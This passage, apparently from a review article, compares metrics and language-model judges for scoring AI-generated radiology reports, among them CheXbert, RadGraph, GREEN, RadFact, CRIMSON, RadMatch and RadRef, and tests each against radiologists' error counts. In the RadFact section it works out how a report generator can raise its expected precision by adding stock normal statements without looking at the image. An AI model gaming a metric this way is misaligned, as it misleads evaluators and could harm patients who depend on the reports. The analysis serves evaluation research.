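A regression can weigh the metrics it combines, but it can't recover anything that all of them miss. A radiologist also can't tell from a prediction of 1.64 errors which statements to correct. The first version was fitted to the total number of errors, so a trivial error counted as much as a dangerous one.

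### What the labels and graphs leave out

Irvin and colleagues show their labeler's output for a sample report that mentions "old right rib fractures" and mild degenerative changes in the spine. The labeler marks fracture as present but gives the degenerative changes no label. A candidate report that described a new fracture on the left would match the fracture label. Longer lists of labels help. RadEval includes a labeler with 55 labels, and Jain and colleagues mention PadChest, a dataset with 174 findings and 104 anatomical locations. But longer lists include rarer findings, and a labeler has fewer examples of those to learn from.

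Combining the mentions loses more detail. "Moderate left effusion, no right effusion" has one present mention and one absent mention, so the whole report gets "effusion: present". Severity is lost too, so a trace of fluid and a chest half full of it get the same label. And if the F1 calculation counts blanks as absent, a candidate that never mentions pneumothorax scores as well as one that rules it out, even when the X-ray was ordered to check for it.

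Labelers also make mistakes, more often on some findings than others, and average accuracy hides the difference. CheXbert's F1 is 0.940 for atelectasis and 0.919 for pleural effusion, but 0.664 for lung lesion and 0.534 for other pleural abnormality. In the earlier example, BLEU rewarded a report that replaced a nodule with "lungs are clear". The checklist should catch that error, but it has to rely on the lung lesion label, one of CheXbert's weakest.

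A labeler's accuracy may also change from one hospital to another. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a 2026 system whose developers built their own labeler because CheXbert's performance varied on their data. In RadEval's benchmark, the report generator CheXagent has a 14-label F1 of 55.1 (out of 100) on MIMIC-CXR but only 5.5 on ReXGradient, a collection from many US sites. Its RadGraph F1 barely changes, from 26.8 to 25.9. CheXbert may mislabel the ReXGradient reports, or most of those patients may have normal chests, leaving few findings labeled present to match. The scores alone can't distinguish these explanations.

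RadGraph's extractor has a similar problem. It found entities with an F1 of 0.94 on MIMIC-CXR reports and 0.91 on reports from Stanford, but its F1 for relations was only 0.82 and 0.73. A radiologist scored 0.95 and 0.75 on relations, so the task itself was apparently ambiguous on the Stanford reports. A word-for-word copy of the reference yields the same graph, including the same extraction errors, and scores 1. Alzughaibi's inference that even faithful reports cannot reach a RadGraph F1 of 1 is therefore true only of reports worded differently from the reference. The extractor's mistakes put these paraphrases at a further disadvantage.

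Uncertainty is a problem for both methods. In tests on 1,000 reports, the CheXpert labeler had an average F1 of 0.948 for detecting mentions and 0.899 for negation, but 0.770 for uncertainty. Its "uncertain" label covers both a radiologist's doubt, as in "may represent mild edema", and ambiguous phrasing, as in "heart size is stable". In the CheXpert data, consolidation is uncertain in 12.8% of studies and present in 6.8%. Anyone who reduces the labels to present or not present has to assign the uncertain cases to one of the two, and for consolidation that choice affects more studies than are labeled present. RadGraph keeps uncertainty as a separate type, but types must match exactly, so changing "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia" lowers the score as much as changing it to "no pneumonia".

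Finally, both methods give trivial and serious findings equal weight. In the nodule example, by a hand calculation, the stock-phrase report that missed the nodule scores about 0.63 on RadGraph F1, while the report that described the nodule but reworded the normal findings scores about 0.5. "Heart", "size" and "normal" contribute three entities, while "nodule" contributes one. RaTEScore, another metric in RadEval, tries to reduce this problem by matching synonyms and weighting entities by their diagnostic importance.

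### False findings and omissions

Schwartz and colleagues also included both methods in their same-image comparison. As before, each percentage is the share of report pairs that a metric ranked correctly.

| Metric | False findings | Omissions | Both | τ_b for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXbert F1 | 56.2% | 63.6% | 59.3% | 0.152 |
| RadGraph F1 | 67.2% | 49.7% | 65.3% | 0.284 |

CheXbert F1, which compares labels, was better than chance only at recognizing omissions, and RadGraph F1, which compares entity graphs, only at recognizing false findings. A researcher would therefore use RadGraph F1 to check whether a generator invents findings and CheXbert F1 to check whether it misses disease.

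The formulas don't obviously explain this split, since F1 weights false and missed items equally. The selection effect that may have hurt BLEU on ReXVal could have helped RadGraph F1, because the candidates chosen for high RadGraph F1 contained relatively few false findings.

RadEval offers a second test, with 208 reference reports and three machine-generated candidates for each. Here a good metric should correlate negatively with the number of significant errors. Among candidates for the same reference, CheXbert F1 had a τ_b of −0.503 with omissions, and the 55-label version had −0.512. The next best metric was GREEN, a language-model judge, at −0.250. This is good evidence that label scores detect missed findings, because the candidates weren't chosen using any metric. No metric, including RadGraph F1, did significantly better than chance on false findings.

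When the researchers pooled all 624 candidates, CheXbert F1 was the only metric with a statistically significant correlation in the wrong direction, with higher scores accompanying more errors (τ_b = 0.074). One possible reason is that patients with several abnormalities give a generator more present labels to match and more chances to make errors. If so, the pooled figure again reflects differences between patients.

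Schwartz and colleagues also had two radiologists mark errors in 100 generated reports on different images. CheXbert F1 ranked 64.2% of pairs correctly by the first radiologist's count of omissions, but only 51.6% by the second's. RadGraph F1 was not significantly better than chance at ranking pairs by either radiologist's count of false findings. Its advantage on false findings in ReXVal may therefore not extend to the reports people want to score.

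### Use on leaderboards

In 2025 and 2026, researchers still routinely reported these metrics, but increasingly alongside language-model judges. *Automated Chest X-ray Report Generation Remains Unsolved* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2025) describes the ReXrank Challenge, which compared 24 systems on test data including a private set of 10,000 studies. The paper reports CheXbert similarity (under the name SembScore), RadGraph F1 and 1/RadCliQ-v1. But the organizers ranked the systems by FineRadScore, in which a language model checks a report line by line and grades the severity of its errors.

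The choice of metric affected the ranking. On the private test set, the system MoERad-IU had the highest RadGraph F1 (0.247) and the best RadCliQ-v1, but FineRadScore ranked it sixth and ranked MedVersa first, with a RadGraph F1 of 0.202. MoERad-IU did best on normal chests, leading on several metrics, but came 13th on abnormal ones. So a high overall RadGraph F1 can come largely from describing healthy patients in the expected terms.

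Zhang and colleagues also found that the older metrics agree closely with one another. On one dataset, 1/RadCliQ-v1 had a correlation of 0.90 with BERTScore and 0.84 with RadGraph F1. They suggest that these metrics capture similar aspects of quality, but some of the agreement is automatic if RadCliQ-v1 is computed partly from the other two. Correlations between the older metrics and the language-model judges were mostly below 0.60.

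RadGraph F1 is also still used to evaluate single systems. In August 2026, Alzughaibi reported a mean of 0.251 for the generator RadVLM on 3,000 chest X-rays. This figure is hard to interpret on its own because wrong findings, missing findings and unusual wording can all lower it. The score also depends on which version of RadGraph F1 is used. RadEval reports scores of 27.4, 24.8 and 17.6 for CheXagent on the same reports under three versions, which differ in what they count as a match.

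### Conditions for using structured labels

Scoring by structured labels requires an agreed vocabulary, a reliable extractor and a reference text to label. Chest radiology already had much of the vocabulary. Irvin and colleagues followed a professional society's glossary where they could, and had a radiologist review 1,000 reports to check that the observations could feasibly be extracted. Jain and colleagues ran three pilot rounds with radiologists before settling on their entities and relations. The vocabulary also has to include the distinctions that matter to the reader. If the side of an effusion affects treatment, labels that don't record the side will miss the error of mistaking left for right, even if a program extracts them accurately.

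Researchers can establish an extractor's reliability only by comparing its output with human annotations, separately for each label and on the kind of text they intend to score. An extractor that works well on radiologists' reports may not work well on generated reports, which may be worded differently. If it misreads one kind of report more often than the other, its errors will look like disagreements between the reports.

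The reference has to be correct as well as available. If a radiologist overlooks a small nodule and the candidate report mentions it, scoring by either labels or graphs counts the nodule as a false finding. The reference labels can also come from the images instead of a report. Irvin and colleagues had three radiologists label the images for 200 of their studies and took the majority vote. Scoring against these labels avoids extraction errors on the reference side, but still requires experts who can examine the source and fill in the list of labels.

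## How do language-model judges count errors finding by finding?

A language-model judge compares a candidate report with a reference report and lists the differences. It doesn't need a fixed list of labels, and it can usually match "minor fluid at the left lung base" to "small left effusion". But its designers still have to decide what counts as one finding, which differences are errors, and how much each error matters. GREEN, RadFact, CRIMSON and RadMatch, four judges published between 2024 and 2026, differ mainly in these decisions.

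*RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its judge with two short reports on the same CT scan, ordered to rule out a pulmonary embolism (a clot in a lung artery). The reference report states that there is no embolism, and describes moderate edema (fluid in the lung tissue), moderate effusions on both sides, a mildly enlarged heart, and stable spondylosis (wear of the spine). The candidate report agrees about the heart, but it never mentions an embolism, states that there is no edema, adds a pneumonia, calls the right effusion small, and calls the spondylosis worsening. The paper scores this pair only with RadMatch, so the other scores for it below are hand calculations.

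### GREEN

Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, had GPT-4 compare 100,000 pairs of reports and then trained a smaller open model to imitate its answers. The prompt lists the same six error types that Yu and colleagues gave their radiologists, from false findings to omitted comparisons. For each type, the judge counts significant and insignificant errors separately and explains each one. It also lists the findings on which the reports agree. The score is

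GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

or 0 if nothing matches. Insignificant errors don't affect it.

In a sample answer, the candidate places a hazy area in the wrong part of the right lung. GPT-4 counts one significant location error and three matched findings, so GREEN is 3/4 = 0.75. Two of the three matches are statements that something is normal.

In the CT example, suppose the judge matches the heart and the effusions and counts three significant errors: the denied edema, the added pneumonia and the missing statement about an embolism. GREEN is then 2/(2 + 3) = 0.40. If both reports also contained the same three statements of normal findings, the score would rise to 5/8 ≈ 0.63 with no change in the errors. Stock sentences can therefore inflate GREEN, much as they inflate BLEU.

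GREEN is closely related to F1. If every error is significant and is either an unsupported claim or an omission, then F1 = 2 × GREEN/(1 + GREEN), so the two scores rank reports identically. Unlike F1, the judge can also ignore trivial errors and classify errors by type.

The prompt limits the judge to findings that appear in both reports, which would exclude the false findings and omissions that its first two error categories cover. The models apparently did not follow this instruction, since a sample summary of GREEN's output includes both kinds of error.

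### RadFact

Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues (2024), in *MAIRA-2*, designed RadFact around a simpler question. For each statement, does the other report entail it? In other words, would a person who accepts the other report have to accept the statement? RadFact splits both reports into sentences with one finding each, and a language model answers the question for every sentence, in both directions:

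- Logical precision is the share of the candidate's sentences that the reference entails.
- Logical recall is the share of the reference's sentences that the candidate entails.

Unlike BLEU scores, these numbers have a plain meaning. The generator MAIRA-2 matched or beat earlier systems on MIMIC-CXR, but its logical precision was only 52.9%, which means the radiologists' reports did not support almost half of the sentences it generated.

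In the CT example, the candidate has six findings if the left and right effusions count separately. The reference entails two of them, the enlarged heart and the moderate left effusion, so precision is 2/6 ≈ 0.33. The candidate entails only one of the reference's five findings, the enlarged heart, so recall is 1/5 = 0.20.

Entailment is strict, so calling a moderate effusion small fails the test as completely as inventing a pneumonia. In one example from the *MAIRA-2* paper, the reference mentions calcification in the aortic knob, a bend in the body's main artery. The candidate describes an uncoiled aorta "with calcification". RadFact counted the reference's finding as missed, although MAIRA-2 had correctly drawn a box around the knob on the image.

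Some disagreements also count twice. The candidate's "no edema" lowers precision, and the reference's "moderate edema" lowers recall. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?*, avoid this by distinguishing contradiction from silence. Their judge model, Jev, estimates the probability that the other report supports a statement, contradicts it or does not address it. They then add up these probabilities:

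errors = Σ over candidate statements (p_contradicted + p_unaddressed) + Σ over reference statements (p_unaddressed)

A contradiction enters the sum only from the candidate's side, so the edema counts once.

RadFact's precision also rewards safe guesses. *Clinical Reasoning Under a Partially Observed Objective* (2026), which describes an entry to a contest scored largely by RadFact, works out when an extra statement raises expected precision. If the reference entails e of a candidate's n statements, precision is p = e/n. Adding a statement with probability q of being entailed changes the expected precision to (e + q)/(n + 1), which is higher than p exactly when q > p. Suppose a generator has 5 of 10 statements right, and 80% of reference reports say "no pneumothorax". If it adds that sentence without looking at the image, its expected precision rises from 0.50 to 5.8/11 ≈ 0.53.

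Scoring only abnormal findings is one way to remove this incentive. *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025) reports two versions of RadFact for CT, one with normal statements and one without. But the version without normal statements would not penalize the missing answer about the embolism.

### CRIMSON

Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, also leave out normal findings, because radiologists differ in how many they mention. Their main addition is a scale of severity. GPT-5.2 reads both chest X-ray reports together with the patient's age and the reason for the examination, and gives each abnormal finding a weight:

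- 1 if it is urgent, such as a tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air puts pressure on the heart and lungs
- 0.5 if it calls for action but is not urgent, such as a nodule or a moderate effusion
- 0.25 if it is worth recording but needs no action, such as an extra rib
- 0 if it is expected or benign

The patient's age can change the weight. Calcification of the aorta is expected at 75, but at 25 it may need follow-up.

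When both reports contain a finding, the judge checks eight attributes, including location, severity, size and certainty. Each significant attribute error has a weight of 0.5. A matched finding with weight w and total attribute errors a earns a credit of w × w/(w + a). The score is

CRIMSON = (total credit − weight of false findings) / weight of all findings in the reference

A perfect report scores 1, and an omitted finding earns no credit. If the penalty for false findings exceeds the credit by A, the score is −A/(1 + A), which never falls below −1. A report with only normal findings scores 0, unless the reference is normal too.

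Suppose that in the CT example the edema has a weight of 1, the effusions, the enlarged heart and the pneumonia have 0.5 each, and the spondylosis has 0. The reference findings then total 2. If the judge rates the difference in the right effusion as negligible, the candidate gets 0.5 for the effusions and 0.5 for the enlarged heart, and loses 0.5 for the false pneumonia. Its score is (1 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.25. Correctly ruling out an embolism wouldn't change the score, because CRIMSON doesn't score normal findings.

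Under the credit formula, the same mistake removes a smaller share of the credit for a more dangerous finding, which is questionable. An urgent pneumothorax reported on the wrong side earns 1 × 1/(1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67, or two thirds of its full credit, while a nodule reported on the wrong side earns 0.25 out of 0.5, or half. Baharoon and colleagues defend partial credit by arguing that an imprecise finding still directs the radiologist's attention to the abnormality. This makes sense if a radiologist checks the image before anyone acts on the report, but not if a doctor relies on the report to place a chest drain.

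They also tested whether metrics rank reports in the order that three chest radiologists agreed on. CRIMSON passed all 30 cases and GREEN, the next best, passed 10. But the test favours CRIMSON because the cases illustrate CRIMSON's own design principles. Three of the cases depend on patient context, which the other metrics don't use, and every other metric failed all three.

### RadMatch

Corbière and colleagues divide the work into separate stages, and the software stores the result of each:

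1. Extraction. A language model reads each report on its own and lists its findings, including normal ones. It records whether each is normal or abnormal, its side, any measurements, any change since an earlier examination, and a significance tier.
2. Matching. A second step links findings in the two reports that concern the same thing, whether or not they agree.
3. Grading. Fixed rules compare properties such as side and normal or abnormal status. The language model grades the rest, such as location, severity and certainty. A difference is major if it would change the patient's management and minor otherwise.

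Findings fall into four significance tiers. Critical findings need a response within minutes, and urgent ones within hours or days. Notable findings need follow-up, further tests or treatment, and routine findings need none of these. An error is significant if it falls in any tier except routine. The tier also depends on why the doctor ordered the scan. "No pulmonary embolism" would be routine in a general screening, but it is critical here because it answers the doctor's question.

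Matching is many-to-many, so several findings in one report can match one or more in the other. In the example, the reference's bilateral effusions match both of the candidate's effusions, so splitting the finding in two doesn't create an error. The two statements about edema also match because they concern the same condition, and their disagreement counts as one status error rather than an omission plus a false finding.

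Each match or unmatched finding then receives one of five verdicts. A match is correct if there are no differences, partial if all differences are minor, and incorrect if any is major. An unmatched reference finding counts as missing, and an unmatched candidate finding counts as spurious, RadMatch's term for an unsupported claim.

| Reference | Candidate | Verdict | Tier | Significant error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
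| no pulmonary embolism | not mentioned | missing | critical | yes |
| moderate edema | no edema | incorrect | urgent | yes |
| not mentioned | pneumonia | spurious | urgent | yes |
| moderate effusions on both sides | small right effusion, moderate left effusion | partial | notable | no |
| mildly enlarged heart | mildly enlarged heart | correct | notable | no |
| stable spondylosis | worsening spondylosis | incorrect | routine | no |

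The final count is three significant errors. Two are for reference findings that the candidate misses or contradicts, and one is for an unsupported claim. The spondylosis error appears only in a second count that includes routine findings. Denying an urgent edema is an urgent error, even though "no edema" would be a routine statement on its own, because an error takes the highest tier of the findings involved.

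RadMatch treats anything the reference report doesn't mention as normal, so it counts an unmatched candidate finding as an error only if the finding describes an abnormality. A generator can therefore add "no fracture" without penalty, even if the image shows a fracture that the radiologist failed to mention.

### Agreement with radiologists' error counts

In ReXVal, six radiologists counted the errors in 200 reports. RadMatch's count of all errors agreed with theirs at a Kendall's τ_b of 0.79, and Ostmeier and colleagues calculated a τ_b of 0.81 between the radiologists themselves. Both values are pooled across patients.

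Corbière and colleagues compare RadMatch's 0.79 with GREEN's 0.63, but RadMatch's figure is for a count and GREEN's is for a ratio. Ostmeier and colleagues had already found that adding up the errors GREEN lists gives 0.79. A similar pattern appears on significant errors in ReXVal, where researchers calculated τ_b separately for four groups of 50 reports.

| Judge | τ_b of the normalized score | τ_b of the error count |
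|---|---|---|
| GREEN | 0.62–0.70 | 0.71–0.80 |
| CRIMSON | 0.61–0.71 | 0.72–0.74 |
| CRIMSON, errors weighted by severity | | 0.77–0.80 |
| RadMatch | | 0.73–0.77 |

Here too, Corbière and colleagues compare RadMatch with the normalized scores, the best of which is 0.71. The error counts in *CRIMSON* are about as good as RadMatch's, and the weighted count is slightly better.

Counts have an advantage over ratios because the radiologists also produced counts. Longer reports give both the radiologists and the judge more chances to find errors, and a ratio removes much of this shared effect. The effect can be large. Huang and colleagues tested 200 pairs from RadEvalExpert, the set of machine-generated reports that accompanies *RadEval*. They combined the same judgments from Jev into a sum of errors and into an F1 score, which is a ratio. The sum had a τ_b of 0.320 with the radiologists' counts,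 and the F1 score had 0.111. On another dataset the difference was small.

An error count may be no better than a ratio for choosing between two reports. Ostmeier and colleagues showed two radiologists X-rays, each with two candidate reports, and asked which report they preferred. GREEN's ratio matched their preference 62% of the time and its error count 57%, although the confidence intervals overlap widely.

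Pooling matters for judges as it did for BLEU. On the full RadEvalExpert set, Huang and colleagues counted the findings in both reports without checking any of them. This gave a τ_b of 0.261, higher than GREEN's 0.180.

RadMatch's lead over CRIMSON on significant errors in RadEvalExpert also shrinks, from 0.27 to 0.10, when only reports on the same patient are compared. RadPref, a dataset from Baharoon and colleagues, has two candidate reports for each of 100 references, with quality ratings from three radiologists. For both RadMatch and CRIMSON, the difference between the two candidates' scores correlated with the difference in their ratings, with a τ_b of 0.64.

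Still, RadMatch's advantage on significant errors also appeared outside its developers' own tests. Huang and colleagues ran it with a different language model on the 200 RadEvalExpert pairs, and it reached 0.485 on significant errors, against 0.259 for Jev and 0.186 for RadFact. These values are also pooled, and the sample's 69 same-patient comparisons were too few to separate RadMatch from Jev.

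### An audit of RadMatch's decisions

A correlation can't show whether a judge found the right errors. A judge that misses one real error and flags a false one gets the same count as a judge that makes no mistakes. Corbière and colleagues therefore had three radiologists review RadMatch's individual decisions on 60 studies (48 CT scans and 12 chest X-rays). Most of the candidate reports came from report generators. Each radiologist reviewed 20 studies and confirmed or corrected every match, error and grade.

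The radiologists confirmed 98.5% of the matching decisions and 93.6% of the errors that RadMatch counted. They disagreed with RadMatch much more about severity. Of 100 errors that RadMatch called significant, they kept 75, downgraded 21 to insignificant and rejected 4. They also upgraded 10 errors that RadMatch had called insignificant and added 3 that it had missed. By their count, RadMatch had correctly labeled 75 of the 88 significant errors, or 85%.

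RadMatch tends to exaggerate severity, especially on abdominal CT, where the radiologists kept only 43 of the 61 errors it rated significant. Its total error count was still within one of the corrected total in 88% of studies.

These figures probably overstate RadMatch's agreement with radiologists somewhat. The radiologists saw each decision before judging it, and people tend to accept a plausible answer they are shown. Corbière and colleagues acknowledge that the audit measures how often radiologists accept RadMatch's decisions on review, not how often a radiologist working alone would make the same ones. Only one radiologist reviewed each study, and radiologists often disagree about which errors are significant.

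### Decomposition or a single call

RadMatch usually makes three or four language-model calls for each pair of chest X-ray reports. To measure how much the extra calls help, Corbière and colleagues gave the same model, Gemma 4 31B, both reports in a single call and asked how many significant errors the candidate contained. The comparison includes their own dataset, MetricEval-BodyCT, which has 100 CT reports and three edited copies of each. Most of the copies contain deliberate errors. The table gives the pooled τ_b with radiologists' counts.

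| Dataset and errors | Single call | RadMatch |
|---|---|---|
| ReXVal, all errors | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| RadEvalExpert, significant errors | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| RadPref, all errors | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| MetricEval-BodyCT, significant errors | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| MetricEval-BodyCT, all errors | 0.66 | 0.53 |

The single call did about as well on the first four and clearly better on all errors in CT reports. Decomposition doesn't bring a judge's ranking closer to the radiologists'. Huang and colleagues similarly found that, with Jev, splitting reports into atomic findings instead of ordinary sentences raised τ_b by only about 0.015 on each of two datasets, which could be chance.

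Decomposition may help separate serious errors from trivial ones. On MetricEval-BodyCT, radiologists found an average of 2.64 errors per report, of which 0.77 were significant. The single call was asked to count only significant errors but averaged 2.40, and its counts tracked insignificant errors as closely as significant ones. RadMatch averaged 1.15, and its counts tracked mainly significant errors. But on RadEvalExpert, the single call came closer to the radiologists' average of 3.94 significant errors, with 3.43 against RadMatch's 2.18.

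Splitting a report can also introduce errors. *FactEHR* (2024) compares language models that break clinical notes into separate facts, and the number of facts varied widely between models. Most of the extracted facts were accurate, but many extractions left out large parts of the note. If RadMatch's extraction step skips a reference finding, no later step can count it as an omission. The software checks that every extracted finding ends up either matched or unmatched, but this check can't detect a finding that was never extracted.

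Conversely, a judge can split findings too finely. Corbière and colleagues used a language model to identify why RadMatch and the radiologists disagreed on the 20 ReXVal pairs where they differed most. In four of the eleven cases where RadMatch counted too many errors, it had divided one clinical judgment into several findings. RadMatch's extraction prompt has long rules to prevent this. For example, a bowel obstruction and the swollen loops that reveal it count as one finding, but "no pleural or pericardial effusion" counts as two.

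A chain of calls can also make scores less repeatable. When Huang and colleagues ran RadMatch five times with random sampling of words, only 10% of report pairs got the same score every time. Turning sampling off raised the share to 82%. GREEN, which makes one pass without random sampling, gave identical scores throughout.

The main benefit of decomposition is a record that people can inspect. RadMatch's record links each error to the findings behind it. GREEN explains the errors it finds in free text that is not linked to particular sentences, and nothing checks whether it has covered every finding. RadMatch also separates omissions from unsupported claims, which helped Corbière and colleagues explain why most CT report generators make more significant errors than a fixed report that calls everything normal.

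In one example, the judge counts four significant errors in a generated report. One is a catheter running into the stomach, which the reference report doesn't mention. The patient was on a breathing tube, so the catheter may well have been there and the radiologist may not have reported it. A reviewer who sees the judge's record can check the image and remove that error from the count if the catheter is there.

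## How can a report be scored against the image without a reference report?

A hospital that uses AI to draft reports needs to know whether a draft is sound before a radiologist has written a report. None of the metrics described so far can score the draft without that reference, but a metric could compare the draft with the image instead. Of the problems in radiology, this is the closest to scoring an explanation of an activation, which never has a reference text.

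Even when a reference exists, it can be incomplete. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) compared reports in the CheXpert data with radiologists' annotations of the same images. The reports left out 16 of 142 pleural effusions (11%), 21 of 55 cases of atelectasis (38%) and 14 of 32 enlarged hearts (44%). Some of these omissions may be reasonable, since a radiologist checking the position of a tube in an intensive care patient may not mention a slightly enlarged heart. But if the candidate report leaves out the same finding, comparing the two texts shows no error.

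Schwartz and colleagues made the same-image comparisons while validating RadRef, a metric that needs only the image, the candidate report and the indication.

### From the image to beliefs

RadRef uses a list of 69 chest X-ray findings. For each one, MedGemma-27B, a language model that also accepts images, answers two questions: is the finding present, and is the chest free of it? If p is the probability that the model gives to "yes" on the first question, and a is the same probability on the second, then

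belief = (p + 1 − a)/2

The second question corrects for models that tend to answer yes. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 both times ends up with a belief of (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5, which is no evidence either way. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) found that LLaVA-Med-7B's 2,513 answers were all yes, whatever the X-ray showed.

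A second model, RadVLM-7B, writes five descriptions of the image without being told what to look for. If four of the five mention an effusion, RadRef raises the belief in an effusion to at least 0.8. The descriptions can raise a belief but never lower it.

If the model's answers support both a broad term on the list and a narrower version of it, RadRef keeps only the narrower one so that one abnormality doesn't count twice.

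### From the report to a score

Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, reads the candidate report and marks each finding as asserted, denied or unmentioned. "Possible effusion" counts as an assertion, and "lungs are clear" counts as a denial of every finding it rules out.

The third category prevents an ambiguity. In *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph*, Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) gave language models a checklist of findings from an X-ray and asked whether it supported a sentence such as "no pleural effusion". When the sentence was correct but the checklist didn't mention the finding, one model accepted 1% of the sentences and another accepted 97%. A scoring method therefore has to specify in advance how to treat unmentioned findings.

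RadRef treats silence as neutral. It uses the Brier score, a measure that comes from weather forecasting, and treats the report as a forecast q: 1 for an assertion, 0 for a denial and 1/2 for silence. If the belief is I, the score is

B(q, I) = −[I(q − 1)² + (1 − I)q²]

Silence always gives −1/4. RadRef subtracts this baseline from every score, which leaves

- I − 3/4 for an assertion
- 1/4 − I for a denial
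- 0 for an unmentioned finding.

An assertion gains credit only if the belief is above 3/4, and a denial only if it is below 1/4. Between those values, saying nothing scores best. A correct claim can gain at most 1/4, while a wrong one can lose 3/4. An omission has no separate penalty, but it forgoes the credit that a correct assertion would have earned. At a belief of 0.80, leaving out an effusion forgoes 0.05, while denying it lowers the score by 0.55.

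RadRef then weights the findings. GPT-4o-mini puts each one in a tier according to its relevance to the indication. The tiers have values of 1, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, which RadRef squares, so a finding that the doctor ordered the X-ray to check counts 100 times as much as an unrelated one. The other weight depends on confidence:

max(c, |2I − 1|) × √|I − 1/2|

where c is the share of the five descriptions that mention the finding. This is 0 when the belief is 0.5 and grows as the belief approaches 0 or 1.

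Finally, RadRef adds up the weighted scores and divides the sum by the most credit a report on that image could earn. Otherwise, images with many clear findings would tend to get higher scores. The divisor leaves out the square-root factor, which is never more than √(1/2), so even a perfect report can't score above about 0.71.

### A worked example

Schwartz and colleagues compare two reports on a patient with fever and worsening breathlessness, one by a radiologist and one by MAIRA-2. The table shows three of the findings, with scores calculated from the formulas before weighting. Mediastinal widening means the central part of the chest looks wider than normal.

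| Finding | Belief | Radiologist's report | MAIRA-2's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 0.80 | asserted, +0.05 | unmentioned, 0 |
| Mediastinal widening | 0.36 | unmentioned, 0 | asserted, −0.39 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.02 | denied, +0.23 | denied, +0.23 |

The weights change these proportions greatly. The confidence weight is 0.28 × √0.14 ≈ 0.10 for the widening but 0.96 × √0.48 ≈ 0.67 for the pneumothorax. After weighting and division, the widening lowers MAIRA-2's score by only 0.02, the effusion adds 0.01 to the radiologist's score, and "no pneumothorax" adds 0.08 to each. Across all findings, the radiologist's report scores 0.20 and MAIRA-2's scores 0.04.

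A routine denial added about eight times as much to the score as the effusion, which one of the study's radiologists had marked as missing from MAIRA-2's report. Stock sentences still raise a score, but only when they match the beliefs.

MAIRA-2's report also says that a chest tube has been removed and refers to an earlier PET-CT scan, although the system received only the current image. RadRef doesn't score changes over time, so it largely misses such inventions. It also doesn't score side or severity, so an effusion on the wrong side gets full credit, as it does with the 14 labels.

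### Agreement with radiologists

On ReXVal, RadRef ranked pairs of reports on the same image correctly about as often as GREEN and RadFact, which both use the reference report.

| Metric | False findings | Omissions | Both | τ_b for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRIMSON | 77.7% | 68.7% | 76.9% | 0.480 |
| GREEN | 71.4% | 68.5% | 73.9% | 0.399 |
| RadFact | 76.9% | 55.8% | 72.6% | 0.358 |
| RadRef | 69.8% | 70.2% | 73.1% | 0.353 |

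RadRef does best on omissions, though its lead over GREEN and CRIMSON there could easily be chance. The test puts RadRef at a disadvantage because ReXVal's radiologists judged the candidate reports against the reference report, not the image.

However, the percentages leave out ties, and RadRef gave different scores to only 61.8% of the pairs. If a tie counts as half right, RadRef's agreement falls to 64.3% and CRIMSON's lead grows to 8.3 percentage points. The confidence interval for that lead still includes zero.

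Schwartz and colleagues also define RadRef-FF, a separate count of false findings, as the number of assertions with a belief below 1/4. It ranked 86.7% of the pairs correctly, but its τ_b was only 0.324, probably because such small counts often tie. It would also exclude the mediastinal widening in the example, whose belief of 0.36 is above the threshold.

The second test used the 100 generated reports, half from MAIRA-2 and half from LLaVA-Rad, in which two radiologists had marked errors. They had also marked errors in the original radiologist's report on each image, judging both reports against the image without knowing which was which. RadRef's ranking of the two reports agreed with the radiologists' average omission counts at a τ_b of 0.295 (0.10 to 0.47). The two radiologists agreed with each other at 0.386 (0.20 to 0.55). RadRef came fairly close to that level, but the level was low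 and both estimates are imprecise. Metrics that need a reference can't be tested this way, because the reference is one of the two reports being ranked.

Some of RadRef's success may come from favoring reports with more findings, since radiologists tend to report more findings than LLaVA-Rad. On a larger set of 498 studies, a rule that always prefers the report with more asserted findings chose the radiologist's report over LLaVA-Rad's 62.2% of the time, and RadRef chose it 64.1% of the time. The gap was wider against MAIRA-2, where the rule chose the radiologist's report 56.8% of the time and RadRef chose it 66.5% of the time.

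Among the 100 generated reports, RadRef was no better than chance on false findings by either radiologist's count (50.1% and 51.9%). CRIMSON, which could use the reference, reached about 76% by both counts. If a reference is available, a good judge is clearly better than RadRef at detecting false findings. On omissions, no metric differed significantly from RadRef, but with only 100 reports the study could have missed sizeable differences.

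### Dependence on the image reader

RadRef replaces the reference report with a model's reading of the image, so its score is only as good as that model. Schwartz and colleagues tested four such models on ReXVal. In the table, AUC is the probability that the model assigns a higher belief to a present finding than to an absent one, so 0.5 is guessing. A belief is confident if it is at least 3/4 or at most 1/4.

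| Image reader | AUC | Confident beliefs | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 0.824 | 55.2% | 73.1% |
| Lingshu-32B | 0.696 | 36.2% | 68.6% |
| RadVLM-7B | 0.878 | 6.5% | 60.0% |
| MedGemma-4B | 0.587 | 37.8% | 43.3% |

RadRef did no better than chance with MedGemma-4B, which tends to confirm false findings. When a candidate asserted something that the reference denied, MedGemma-4B's average belief was 0.746, so the average penalty before weighting was only 0.004. With MedGemma-27B, the average belief was 0.302 and the average penalty was 0.448.

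RadVLM-7B was the best at telling present findings from absent ones, but its beliefs usually fell in the middle range, and RadRef gives no credit for claims about those findings. A good image reader needs to be confident as well as accurate.

The wording of the questions also affected agreement. When the researchers put the questions to MedGemma-27B in the vocabulary of SNOMED CT, a standard medical terminology, agreement on omissions fell from 70.2% to 55.7%. The new list was slightly shorter, with 62 terms, but grouping the original findings into 62 concepts left agreement at 69.3%, so the loss came mostly from the wording. RadRef does best on omissions, and even there its performance seems sensitive to wording.

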